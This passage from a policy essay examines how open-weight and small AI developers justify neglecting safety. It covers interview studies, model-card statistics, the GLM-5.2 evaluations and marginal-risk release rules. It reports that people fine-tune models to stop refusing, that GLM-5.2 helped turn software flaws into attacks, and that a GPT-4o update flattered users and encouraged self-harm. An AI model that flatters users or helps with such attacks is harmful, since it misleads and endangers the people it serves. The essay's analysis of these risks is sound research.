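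Widder and Nafus describe participants as placing questions about harm outside their agency, capability or responsibility. Lack of agency means lack of control, as when one participant said of open-source software that you "can't control what people do". Lack of capability means not knowing enough, as when a student building software to detect cancer could not judge the limits of his X-ray data because he did not know how the machine had produced it. Others might have been able to do the work but did not see it as their responsibility, because nobody had assigned it to them. One said that his normal week included no time to think about responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Training would help the student but do little for an employee who has no time for the work.

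Growth made developers less willing or less able to look for harm. One participant knew who used his company's machine-learning framework and was confident that none of them did harm with it. He expected to lose track of users once the company released the framework publicly and had perhaps 10,000 clients. Another said that his company was too focused on growing to be much concerned with ethics, and another feared that ethical questions would drive customers away. These last two reasons have more to do with cost and competition than with who is responsible for safety.

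Some companies required ethics paperwork, but it had low status. Teams often gave it to contractors, and one contractor had written a team's first model card. So a model can have a model card even though the people who know it best never thought about its risks.

Widder and Nafus do not count how many participants gave each reason, so their study shows which reasons developers use but not how common each is. They also had no comparison group of developers who build whole systems alone. Their view that modularity is to blame is therefore an interpretation, though a plausible one, and they accept that the pursuit of profit has a similar effect.

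### Publishing a model for strangers

In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers who are more like the three colleagues. All had published generative AI models on sites such as Hugging Face, and ten had fine-tuned existing models. Many worked for technology companies and also published models as a hobby. The interviews were about how the developers documented their models, which led to the question of who should test for and report problems.

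One developer accepted that his model might treat men and women differently. He saw no need to report this, because the training data was public and people already knew what was in it. He left the testing to others without naming anyone who was doing it, saying that "there might be people who are doing it for specific things".

Other developers tried to disclaim responsibility through legal wording. One developer of story-writing models wanted a licence under which he took no responsibility for anything users did, and he doubted that documentation could prevent misuse. Another said his team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card so that people would know the team was not liable, because "we just provide the files".

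A start-up employee who had worked on both custom and open models said his company tested custom models extensively on the uses that mattered to the customer. For open models, it ran standard benchmarks and told users to check the quality again for their own purposes. The company had the same skills in both cases, but only the customer demanded proof. Part of the difference is reasonable, since nobody can test an open model for every possible use. But a developer can check whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals without knowing who will download it.

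Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study neglected safety testing for reasons unrelated to whose job it was. An academic said that the people who build models are not trained to evaluate the models' risks and "don't really know where to start". The start-up employee thought his company could measure bias and false answers, but said it was concentrating first on efficiency, which it advertised. Taking care also brought one team little reward. The team removed data whose owners had objected to its use and tried to provoke its model into bad behaviour before release, but users showed hardly any interest in the results.

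### Software freedom and inevitability

The replaceability argument is most prominent in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with eleven members of a project that makes free deepfake software. The researchers chose the project because its leaders publicly opposed uses such as fake news and pornography made without consent. The participants, all men, included developers, moderators and users.

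The free-software movement holds that anyone may run a program for any purpose, a principle it calls Freedom 0. The licence of the project Widder and colleagues studied guarantees this freedom, and the project's leaders spoke of the licence as a constraint they could not remove. "We can't do anything about that," one said, although he had helped to choose the licence. By then the project had too many anonymous contributors to change it. But Widder and colleagues think Freedom 0 affected members more as a shared value than as a legal rule. Nobody seriously considered an alternative, and one moderator thought that giving up open source would kill the project.

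The leaders also discussed a filter that would block pornographic videos and a watermark that would label every video as fake. They decided against both because anyone could remove them from the public code. One leader also feared that users would move to an unrestricted copy of the software, whose community would have no moderators or ethical rules.

Another participant thought that restrictions would stop many people, because those who want to make abusive videos usually care little about how the software works, and only very good programmers could remove a restriction. He was right that a precaution can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. But one good programmer could publish an unrestricted copy for all the others, so the benefit depends on how soon that happens and how easy the copy is to find. Someone could likewise remove the refusals from an open-weight model and publish the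 result.

Many members believed that deepfakes would spread whatever they did. One leader, discussing the likelihood that someone had used the project's software to try to influence an election, said they would otherwise have used another app. He also said that such things would come about "whether or not I participated". He had some evidence for this, because the original face-swapping program was public before the project began and there were several competitors.

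But members also took pride in making a difficult technology available to ordinary people, and the leaders were working to make the results more realistic. If the software gives honest users something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, it probably gives dishonest users the same thing. A developer can't consistently count the help to honest users as an achievement and dismiss the help to dishonest users because other software exists.

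Participants gave other reasons. Some compared themselves to paint manufacturers, whom nobody blames for an offensive painting. Some thought a flood of harmless deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video. Others thought the danger was small because convincing fakes required skill and expensive hardware. That was a factual claim that others could check, but it would become less true as the leaders improved the software.

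### What authors write about their own papers

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 10% in effect declined, for instance by writing "not applicable". The share was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications. The conference had allowed this for very theoretical work, so these figures partly reflect its instructions.

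The next year, NeurIPS asked authors to focus on negative effects but no longer required a statement. About a third of the papers included one. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 231.

| What the authors did | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warned about use outside the intended settings, or other misuse | 41 | 18% |
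| Mentioned malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Said that theoretical work has no effect on society | 18 | 8% |
| Proposed a way to reduce a harm | 26 | 11% |
| Put such a measure into practice | 5 | 2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that authors who blamed malicious users or unsuitable applications were implying that they could not prevent the harm. This may be unfair to some of those authors, since the conference had asked them to name possible harms, and any precaution has to start with identifying a harm. The low figures in the last two rows are better evidence of neglect, because the guidelines also asked authors to discuss how to reduce the harms they named.

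Authors often left that work to the practitioners who would apply their method, telling them to take care but giving little guidance on how. Others left it to future research, or treated the harm as a problem for their whole subfield. In a paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, the researchers accepted that clustering can raise problems of fairness and privacy, but did not expect their research to add any harm "beyond what is already known".

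This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a piece of work adds to what already exists. It is a good argument if the added risk is negligible. But a long series of papers can make a technique much more powerful even if each adds only a little, and then no author has to answer for the total added risk.

Some of the conference's ethics reviewers accepted similar reasoning. In 14 of 96 reviews, they described a problem as belonging to the wider field. One wrote that the use of certain questionable datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Other reviewers thought authors should discuss a problem more fully even if the whole field shared it.

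### Which argument dominates

*Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) sorts developers' excuses more systematically. It draws on interviews with 40 people in the United States who worked on medical prediction tools, which estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to return to hospital. Some participants played down the harms or their own responsibility for them, and the paper identifies eight ways they did so. The table groups these eight, with reasons from the other studies, under the three arguments that small developers use.

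| Argument | Reasons developers gave |
|---|---|
| Small-chance | My kind of AI carries little risk. My work is purely theoretical. Our deepfakes are too crude to fool anyone. |
| Replaceability | They would have used another app. My paper adds no harm that the field does not already cause. |
| Other's-job | The doctor makes the final decision. The problem is how people use the product. Regulation prevents that harm. It is outside my role. The next engineer will know about bias. |
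| None of these | The benefits justify the risks. Doctors' gut decisions are worse. Health data is no more sensitive than financial data. We do not know how to test for it. |

Developers most often argue that safety is someone else's job. This argument covers four of the eight excuses listed by Nichol and colleagues and most of what Widder and Nafus heard, and it is common among publishers of generative models. Counting excuses is only a rough guide, since some may be far more popular than others, but the argument appears in several kinds of development. The argument that someone else would build the technology anyway is important mainly in the deepfake project, whose members could point to rival programs.

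The small-chance argument is less common, and it takes a different form from the one the three colleagues use. One developer of medical tools thought that bias might be a problem for other technologies, such as devices, but said of his or her own field, "I really don't see a huge amount of risk". Like the theorists and the deepfake makers, this developer based the claim on a feature of the work. Nobody quoted in the interview studies argues that a project is unlikely to be the dangerous one because thousands of others exist.

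That absence is weak evidence about how developers think about catastrophes, because the interviews mostly concerned bias, loss of privacy, faulty predictions and abusive videos. These harms are common, so a developer can hardly dismiss them as one-in-a-million events and has to find another excuse. The same developer might well call an epidemic too unlikely to worry about, but an interviewer would have to ask about one to find out.

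The argument that safety is someone else's job probably carries over better, because it depends on the developer's role and not on the kind of harm. Someone who thinks users are responsible for how a model is used has the same reason to ignore its help with pathogens as to ignore its biased translations. Higher stakes might change some people's minds, but these studies offer little evidence either way. A few NeurIPS authors did mention extreme harms, such as biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues noticed that authors kept repeating a short list of possible misuses, some far more serious than others.

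The age of the evidence also matters. Nichol and colleagues held their interviews in 2019 and 2020, and the NeurIPS statements and both of Widder's studies date from 2022 or earlier. Models could do much less then, and developers had less reason to think their own work might contribute to a catastrophe.

### Developers who accepted responsibility

Some developers of medical tools spoke very differently. One said that if their software wrongly marked a patient as having a condition with a harsh treatment, the blame "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". Another explained that developers of a system for judging insurance claims must choose which mistakes it will make more often, because managers rarely understand that choice. This developer preferred paying too many claims to denying too many. A third had persuaded the analysts at work to stop building predictions around cost.

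Nichol and colleagues found almost no overlap between the people who spoke like this and those who made excuses. However, few of those who recognised a moral problem described doing anything about it. In *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (2023), Nichol, Sankar and colleagues reanalysed the same 40 interviews to look for personal or organisational traits associated with a better understanding of the harms. They found none, though they warn that the sample may have been too small to detect any. Nearly half of the participants worked for organisations with 50 or fewer employees, so the interviews provide no evidence that small developers understand the harms less well than large ones.

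The responsible developers may have differed from the others more in their situation than in their character. The only woman Widder and Nafus interviewed worked on computer vision. A client asked her team to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. The team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team who had watched the videos.

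Other participants also saw clearly whom their work affected. A team that made body-scanning software scanned its own members, who talked openly about how they felt when they saw the results. A man who worked on a general-purpose AI framework found it hard to call his work neutral when friends asked whether he was helping drones kill people.

One team supplied software for detecting whether a picture contains a face, but removed the parts that made it easy to identify whose face it was. The team knew that a determined user could still train a model to do that, though it would take more work. Much the same consideration had led the deepfake leaders to reject their filter, which suggests that developers who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether partial protection is worth having.

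Outside pressure also influenced the deepfake project's leaders. After Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub put the project's page behind a login, the leaders published their statement against misuse, removed pornographic images from the project's pages and adopted a code of conduct. They also banned people who asked for help with pornography. One leader told Widder and colleagues that he would not feel particularly bad if someone misused the software, but would mind if the project's name became attached to the result. The leaders still believed that they could not control users, so a change of mind about responsibility does not explain their actions.

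Similarly, NeurIPS authors who replied to their ethics reviewers were always willing to adopt at least some suggestions. The conference had not yet accepted their papers, so they had an incentive to agree, and most suggestions only required adding text. A stronger test would be whether similar pressure could make developers spend two weeks on a safety check.

Programmers readily accept responsibility for whether their code works. *Whose Code Is It?*, a study with 30 participants by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, examined whether this changes when AI writes much of the code. According to *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), the code felt less like the participants' own as the AI contributed more, but they remained about as willing to answer for software in actual use, so people can evidently accept responsibility for something they don't feel they made.

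Some open-source projects hold contributors responsible for the code they submit, even if AI wrote it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes the rules of CloudNativePG, a database tool, under which "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. The Jaeger project, which makes a tool for tracing faults in software, tells contributors, "You own everything you submit". These rules require contributors to understand, explain and repair their code, but they do not require anyone to consider what a stranger might do with it.

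Widder and colleagues make the same distinction between harms from faulty software and harms from using working software for a bad purpose. Open source deals well with faults because anyone can read the code and see who wrote it. It has no comparable way to trace misuse, and developers feel much less responsible for misuse than for faults.

The Korean protocol assistant poses both kinds of danger. A stranger could misuse it to grow a pathogen. If the extra training has destroyed the base model's refusals, the three colleagues have also introduced a fault. The one who wants the two-week check might have more success persuading the other two by calling it a test for a bug.

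## What open-weight developers do before they release a model

Along with a model's weights, a developer can publish test results, warnings and an account of how it made the model safer. Researchers who counted how many developers do this found that most publish very little.

### From staged release to routine publication

Researchers were sharing model weights long before companies sold access to models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) traces the practice back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and to the Zoo, a collection of models started by the makers of the Caffe software in 2014. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, was open too.

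OpenAI broke with this habit in February 2019. When it announced GPT-2, which could write several convincing paragraphs, it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce false news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Meta tried a different restriction in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Somebody posted them online within about a week. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, and other companies were soon routinely publishing weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases in 2023 and six in 2025, five of them from Chinese companies.

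Developers used to write about releasing models in stages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no mention of staged release in the technical reports and model cards of the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations.

A developer that releases a model's weights has to find problems beforehand, because it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

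### How many models come with tests and warnings

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) made the largest count, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*. They started with the roughly 700,000 models on Hugging Face on 15 June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that were public and ready to use. They scanned the model cards for sections that developers had filled in, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed". About 15.9% of these models had some kind of evaluation, and 2.2%, or roughly 10,000, had a description of risks or limitations. Individuals had contributed nearly 88% of the models.

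To find out which developers describe risks, Chakraborti and colleagues compared 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. In this more transparent group, 23% of model cards reported an evaluation and 7.9% described risks. After adjusting for model size, popularity and other features, the odds that a card described risks were about two and a half times as high if it also reported an evaluation. Larger teams were more likely to describe risks, and developers who had published many models were less likely to.

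Models trained on medical or financial data were no more likely than others to come with warnings. That is surprising if developers decide what to disclose based on how much harm a model could do.

The researchers also looked at 789 of these models that had competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests. Cards for the more accurate models were less likely to describe risks, with the odds falling by 53% for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. Companies were also less likely than other developers to describe risks. Only about 70 of the 789 cards described any, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction fits the theory that competition causes neglect, because developers gained attention from a high score but nothing from being frank about their model's faults.

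Even a completed model card may leave out what the next developer needs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, draws on 500 model cards from Hugging Face. It argues that cards give too little information about which earlier models a model was built on, where its safety training came from and how it has behaved in tests. The three colleagues with the Korean protocol assistant would need all of this to know whether the base model's refusals were ever reliable. The paper also argues that standard open-source licences often make a developer's acceptable-use rules harder to enforce.

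Larger developers do not do much better. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most testing practices suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open weights, and they propose four additional approaches. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none. However, they published the proposal in May 2026, after all these releases, so the developers had not agreed to follow it.

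The ten most popular models of 2025 show the same pattern. The table gives the number of these models whose documents mention each safety measure, however briefly, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

| Safety measure | Models, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing what the model can do after someone has tampered with it | 1 |
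| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies of the model traceable | 0 |

The developers of these models include Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM. Some of them also publish separate filters for dangerous requests, but the table leaves these out because anyone who runs the model can switch them off. None of these companies can plausibly say that hardly anyone will use its model. If they report this little, developers must not be neglecting safety only because they think they are insignificant.

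Developers have also become more secretive about their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. This makes it harder for small developers to check a base model, even if they want to.

### What an empty risk section can mean

A blank section on a model card does not show whether the developer tested the model or, if it didn't, why not. *Open Technical Problems* warns that "no mention" does not mean that a company did nothing. It suggests that the gaps may exist because companies are not using the measures, are using them without saying so, or are waiting for methods that work.

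Individual developers may fail to describe risks because that part of a model card is hard to complete. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study in which people found the risk section the longest and hardest to fill in. The official instructions divide the work between a developer, a specialist in social effects and a project manager, but a hobbyist has to fill all three roles. This would explain why larger teams describe risks more often, even if they don't care more about them or think themselves more dangerous.

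A developer who considered its own chance of causing a catastrophe negligible would leave the risk section of a model card blank, but so would one who had never thought about risk, or one who had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing to report. A completed section does not prove that the developer was careful either, since it may be a disclaimer pasted into every card. The section also covers biased or mistaken answers, so a developer might fill it in conscientiously without considering a catastrophe such as an epidemic.

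Hugging Face could run an experiment to separate some of these explanations. It could give a random selection of developers the shorter instructions and easier tests that Chakraborti and colleagues recommend for small teams. If those developers described more risks than the rest, effort or lack of knowledge would be a large part of the explanation. If they still left the section blank, researchers would have better reason to ask what they believed about the danger.

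### Why Z.ai held back its weights

Researchers can learn more from a developer that changes its behaviour than from a blank model card, because they can look for what else changed. Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes the GLM language models, changed its behaviour in the summer of 2026.

Z.ai is much larger than the three-person company, but with revenue of $105 million in 2025, it was far smaller than the leading American laboratories. Other developers build on its models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Z.ai had released the full weights of its best model, GLM-4.6, with no safeguards designed to resist tampering. It reported the same about Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

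Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without having published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai had published its scores on coding tests but no results on hacking ability, on safeguards, or on whether outsiders could hijack the model while it worked for a user.

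In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the model as Z.ai published it, and notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so the tests show the least that a determined person could get from it.

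SaferAI, a nonprofit, was more critical. It found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's assessment is compatible with CAISI's because CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, and a model can learn to refuse those while still helping with the same work when the request doesn't mention a crime.

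Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk. The delay was fairly short. Lambert lists GLM-5.3 among the open-weight releases of August 2026, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) counted it among the capable open-weight models on 24 September, 100 days after GLM-5.2 came out.

Outside criticism may have caused the delay. CAISI published its findings on 17 July, so the timing fits, and a company that has just read in public that its model helps with hacking has a reason to be more careful with the next one. But Z.ai may also have been responding to the abilities of the new model. GLM-5.2 probably already had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release. A company in that position cannot tell itself that its next model will be one of thousands like it, or that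 somebody else is about to publish the same thing. (This was less clear after July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.)

Z.ai also had much more to lose. Its market value was $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Shavell's theory of parties that cannot pay for the harm they cause predicts that a company will take more care as it grows richer. All these things changed within about half a year, so it is impossible to tell from one delay which of them mattered.

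It would be more informative to know whether Z.ai now tests every model for hacking ability and publishes the results. A company can delay one release to avoid bad publicity and then return to its old habits. And a delay protects people only if someone uses the time, for example to fix the software flaws that the model is good at exploiting.

### Comparable releases

A year earlier, OpenAI had gone further by deliberately trying to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company's researchers gave the model extra training on biological threats and hacking challenges to find out what a capable and malicious group could turn it into. The altered versions were still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did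 not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

*Open Technical Problems*, published in March 2026, identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still calls them uncommon. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously, because there are so many ways to alter a model. A three-person company could not match OpenAI's effort, but the two-week check is meant to answer a much easier question.

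One delay by one company is too little to establish a new norm, and prominent developers kept publishing weights after GLM-5.3. By early December 2026, Moonshot had followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon had an open-weight model called Ergo. Late weights are also not always a sign of caution. In its September ranking, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a separate label to models whose developers have promised weights but not released them, and a developer can break such a promise for commercial or technical reasons.

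### How far open models trail closed ones

Small developers mostly adapt other people's models, so the danger of their work depends heavily on how capable those models are. A common way to measure this is to calculate how long after the first closed model a new open-weight model reached the same test scores. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The table lists his figures alongside other estimates from 2026.

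| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking ability | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July, cited by Hedlin | Leading open-weight models, hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of the tasks that models can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, test scores | 93 days |
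| Raschka, December | Amazon's Ergo, test scores | 177 days |

The size of the gap depends on the test. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI wrote its own programming test and kept the questions private so that no model could have been trained on them. On that test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, an older model. Developers may therefore look closer to the frontier on public tests than they are.

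Even a lag of six months is short, so the common reassurance that a model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm soon goes out of date. A developer may have judged this correctly about a model it fine-tuned in 2025, but that judgement no longer applies if the developer repeats the same procedure with a new base model in December 2026.

A closed model's abilities are also a poor guide to what a malicious person can already get, so the fair comparison for an open-weight model is with models that will help such a person. If Claude Opus 4.7 could help with an attack but refuses to, an equally capable open-weight model that does not refuse gives that person something new.

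### Whether a small developer's model adds any danger

Small developers' best defence is that few people download their models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that about a million models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads, an average of a few dozen per model. If every download were equally likely to lead to a catastrophe, the average model in this group would carry about one forty-millionth of the total danger. The whole group would carry only 2.4%, so these small risks would not add up to a large one.

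But downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Some old models have huge totals because automated software keeps downloading them, while a single download can lead to thousands of private copies. More importantly, a malicious user who wants help with a pathogen will look for a model that is good at biology and does not refuse, and may well find one with 40 downloads.

Some small developers also reach far more people than their size suggests. The organisation lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. If a repackaged model behaves less safely than the original, many people will use it without knowing that.

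The clearest example of small developers adding danger is their release of model copies without safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems*, developers have published thousands of text models trained specifically to stop refusing requests. This training can be quick and cheap, and nobody has found a way to make a model resist it for long. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Hugging Face bans some kinds of models but struggles to find them all.

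Most people who publish such a copy add little to the danger, because similar copies already exist. The first person to publish one of a powerful new model adds much more, as does the first to make a copy run on cheap hardware. A hobbyist can do either. The argument that others would have done it anyway is therefore weakest for the developers who act first, and it becomes stronger with each additional copy.

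Developers of base models could remove some of this danger by filtering their training data. *Open Technical Problems* describes experiments in which researchers filtered out information about biological threats, so that the model never learned it. People who later tampered with the model had trouble getting it to help. One such filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI found that a filter it tried on gpt-oss did not work. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it a textbook that contains it.

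This strengthens the argument that safety is the base-model developer's job, because only that developer can filter the original training data. It would also leave some small developers with more responsibility. If the base model's developer had removed its knowledge of how to grow pathogens, the three colleagues might put some of that knowledge back by training the model on several thousand laboratory protocols.

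The evidence therefore supports most small developers who call their risk negligible. A student who fine-tunes a small model to write poems in Welsh, or posts another compressed copy of a popular chatbot, adds practically nothing to what a dangerous person could already do. The claim is much weaker for a developer who takes a strong new base model and removes its safeguards or adds rare technical knowledge. Team size and download counts do not show which kind of developer someone is.

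### The security case for publishing weights

Defenders of open models point out that when a company keeps its weights secret, outsiders have to trust its account of its own product. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests.

Some safety research is hardly possible without open weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, found that among the studies it assessed, most of those that retrained a model or examined its inner workings needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except send them prompts and read the answers. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, independent safety researchers could directly study a model close to the frontier.

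Many scientists now depend on this access. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers from 2026 that used language models. Among papers that used a single family of models, 44% chose an open-weight family, and among those that used several, 87% included at least one. Mozilla gives examples from outside the laboratory, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who can diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

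Hedlin argues that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and that people around the world will build on whatever is available. If American developers stopped publishing weights, he says, open-weight models would still exist, but the United States would have less influence over their safety. He therefore wants the American government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. This is a version of the replaceability argument, but it supports taking more care with a release instead of less.

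Openness also helps attackers. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, notes that research on open weights can help people defend against unknown attacks, but can also reveal new ways to attack closed models, because open and closed models share features. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but there is no similarly quick way to protect people from a new pathogen.

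Few of these benefits require a developer to publish everything on the first day. *Open Technical Problems* suggests giving a model first to a limited group of testers, watching for unexpected uses, and publishing the weights later. Defenders of openness can reasonably object that the developer then chooses who gets access, which favours well-known laboratories over a student in Nairobi, and that a single tester can leak the weights, as happened with the first LLaMA model. But a leak would leave the public no worse off than an immediate release, and the student would have to wait a few months at most.

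## How release policies and laws treat small contributions to risk

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. This is a judgement about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, so OpenAI could publish gpt-oss without believing it was harmless. Small developers make the same judgement informally when they say their work adds nothing new. Several large laboratories have written it into their safety policies, and California has written a version of it into law.

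### Marginal risk as a release test

Almost any well-informed model looks dangerous when judged on its own. A chatbot that can explain how viruses spread could help a terrorist, but a library could too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. The table applies the paper's six steps to the Korean protocol assistant.

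| Step | What the three colleagues would do |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Describe who might misuse the assistant, how, and with what resources, such as a biology graduate working alone who wants to grow a pathogen. |
| Existing risk | Find out how far this person could get with textbooks, search engines and other models. |
| Existing defences | List what already stands in the way, such as companies that screen orders for DNA. |
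| Evidence of marginal risk | Compare how far people get with the assistant and without it. |
| Ease of new defences | Work out whether anyone could block the added danger, and how soon. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Write down what the answer depends on, such as nobody retraining the assistant to drop its refusals. |

Kapoor and colleagues rated seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may have described the dangers correctly, but they did not show that open models had increased them.

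In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger of hackers finding software flaws automatically, because hackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. People had been making such images in Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open model let non-experts do it easily, and nobody could stop them from running it at home.

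Supporters consider this fairer than judging a model in isolation, because developers aren't blamed when their models repeat what anyone can read on Wikipedia. It also accounts for the risks that closed models already pose. If users can get round a closed model's safeguards, publishing an equally capable open model adds less danger than it would if those safeguards worked.

But the answers go out of date quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. By July 2026, in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did not refuse to turn known flaws into working attacks. A developer that wants to call its model's hacking ability harmless now has to repeat the comparison.

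Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not enough to decide on a release. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI takes over. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers that AI creates. It adds that developers should not express the increase as a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

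### How each release raises the baseline for the next

The result of a marginal risk test depends on what the developer compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

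Suppose that there is a 1% chance each year of a mass-casualty attack with a pathogen, and that each new model makes such an attack slightly easier. A regulator could choose between three rules. A percentage rule lets each release raise the current risk by a tenth. A fixed-step rule lets each release add 0.1 percentage points to the current risk. A total cap lets all releases together add no more than 0.5 points to the original 1%. If every release adds as much as the rule allows, the yearly risk grows like this:

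| Releases so far | Percentage rule | Fixed-step rule | Total cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

Under the percentage rule, the risk is 17 times as high after 30 releases, even though every developer passed the test and could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Later releases also add far more risk than earlier ones. The thirtieth adds about 1.6 points, more than the entire original risk.

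A developer can also pass the fixed-step rule with a model that ought to fail. If the model would add 0.3 points at once, the developer can publish two weaker versions first, so that each of the three releases adds only 0.1. Dividing the asbestos risk into small enough parts hid it in much the same way.

Özcan and colleagues say that OpenAI compared gpt-oss against a baseline that keeps changing. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Those companies may also have judged their models safe, but by then gpt-oss was one of the models they could use for comparison.

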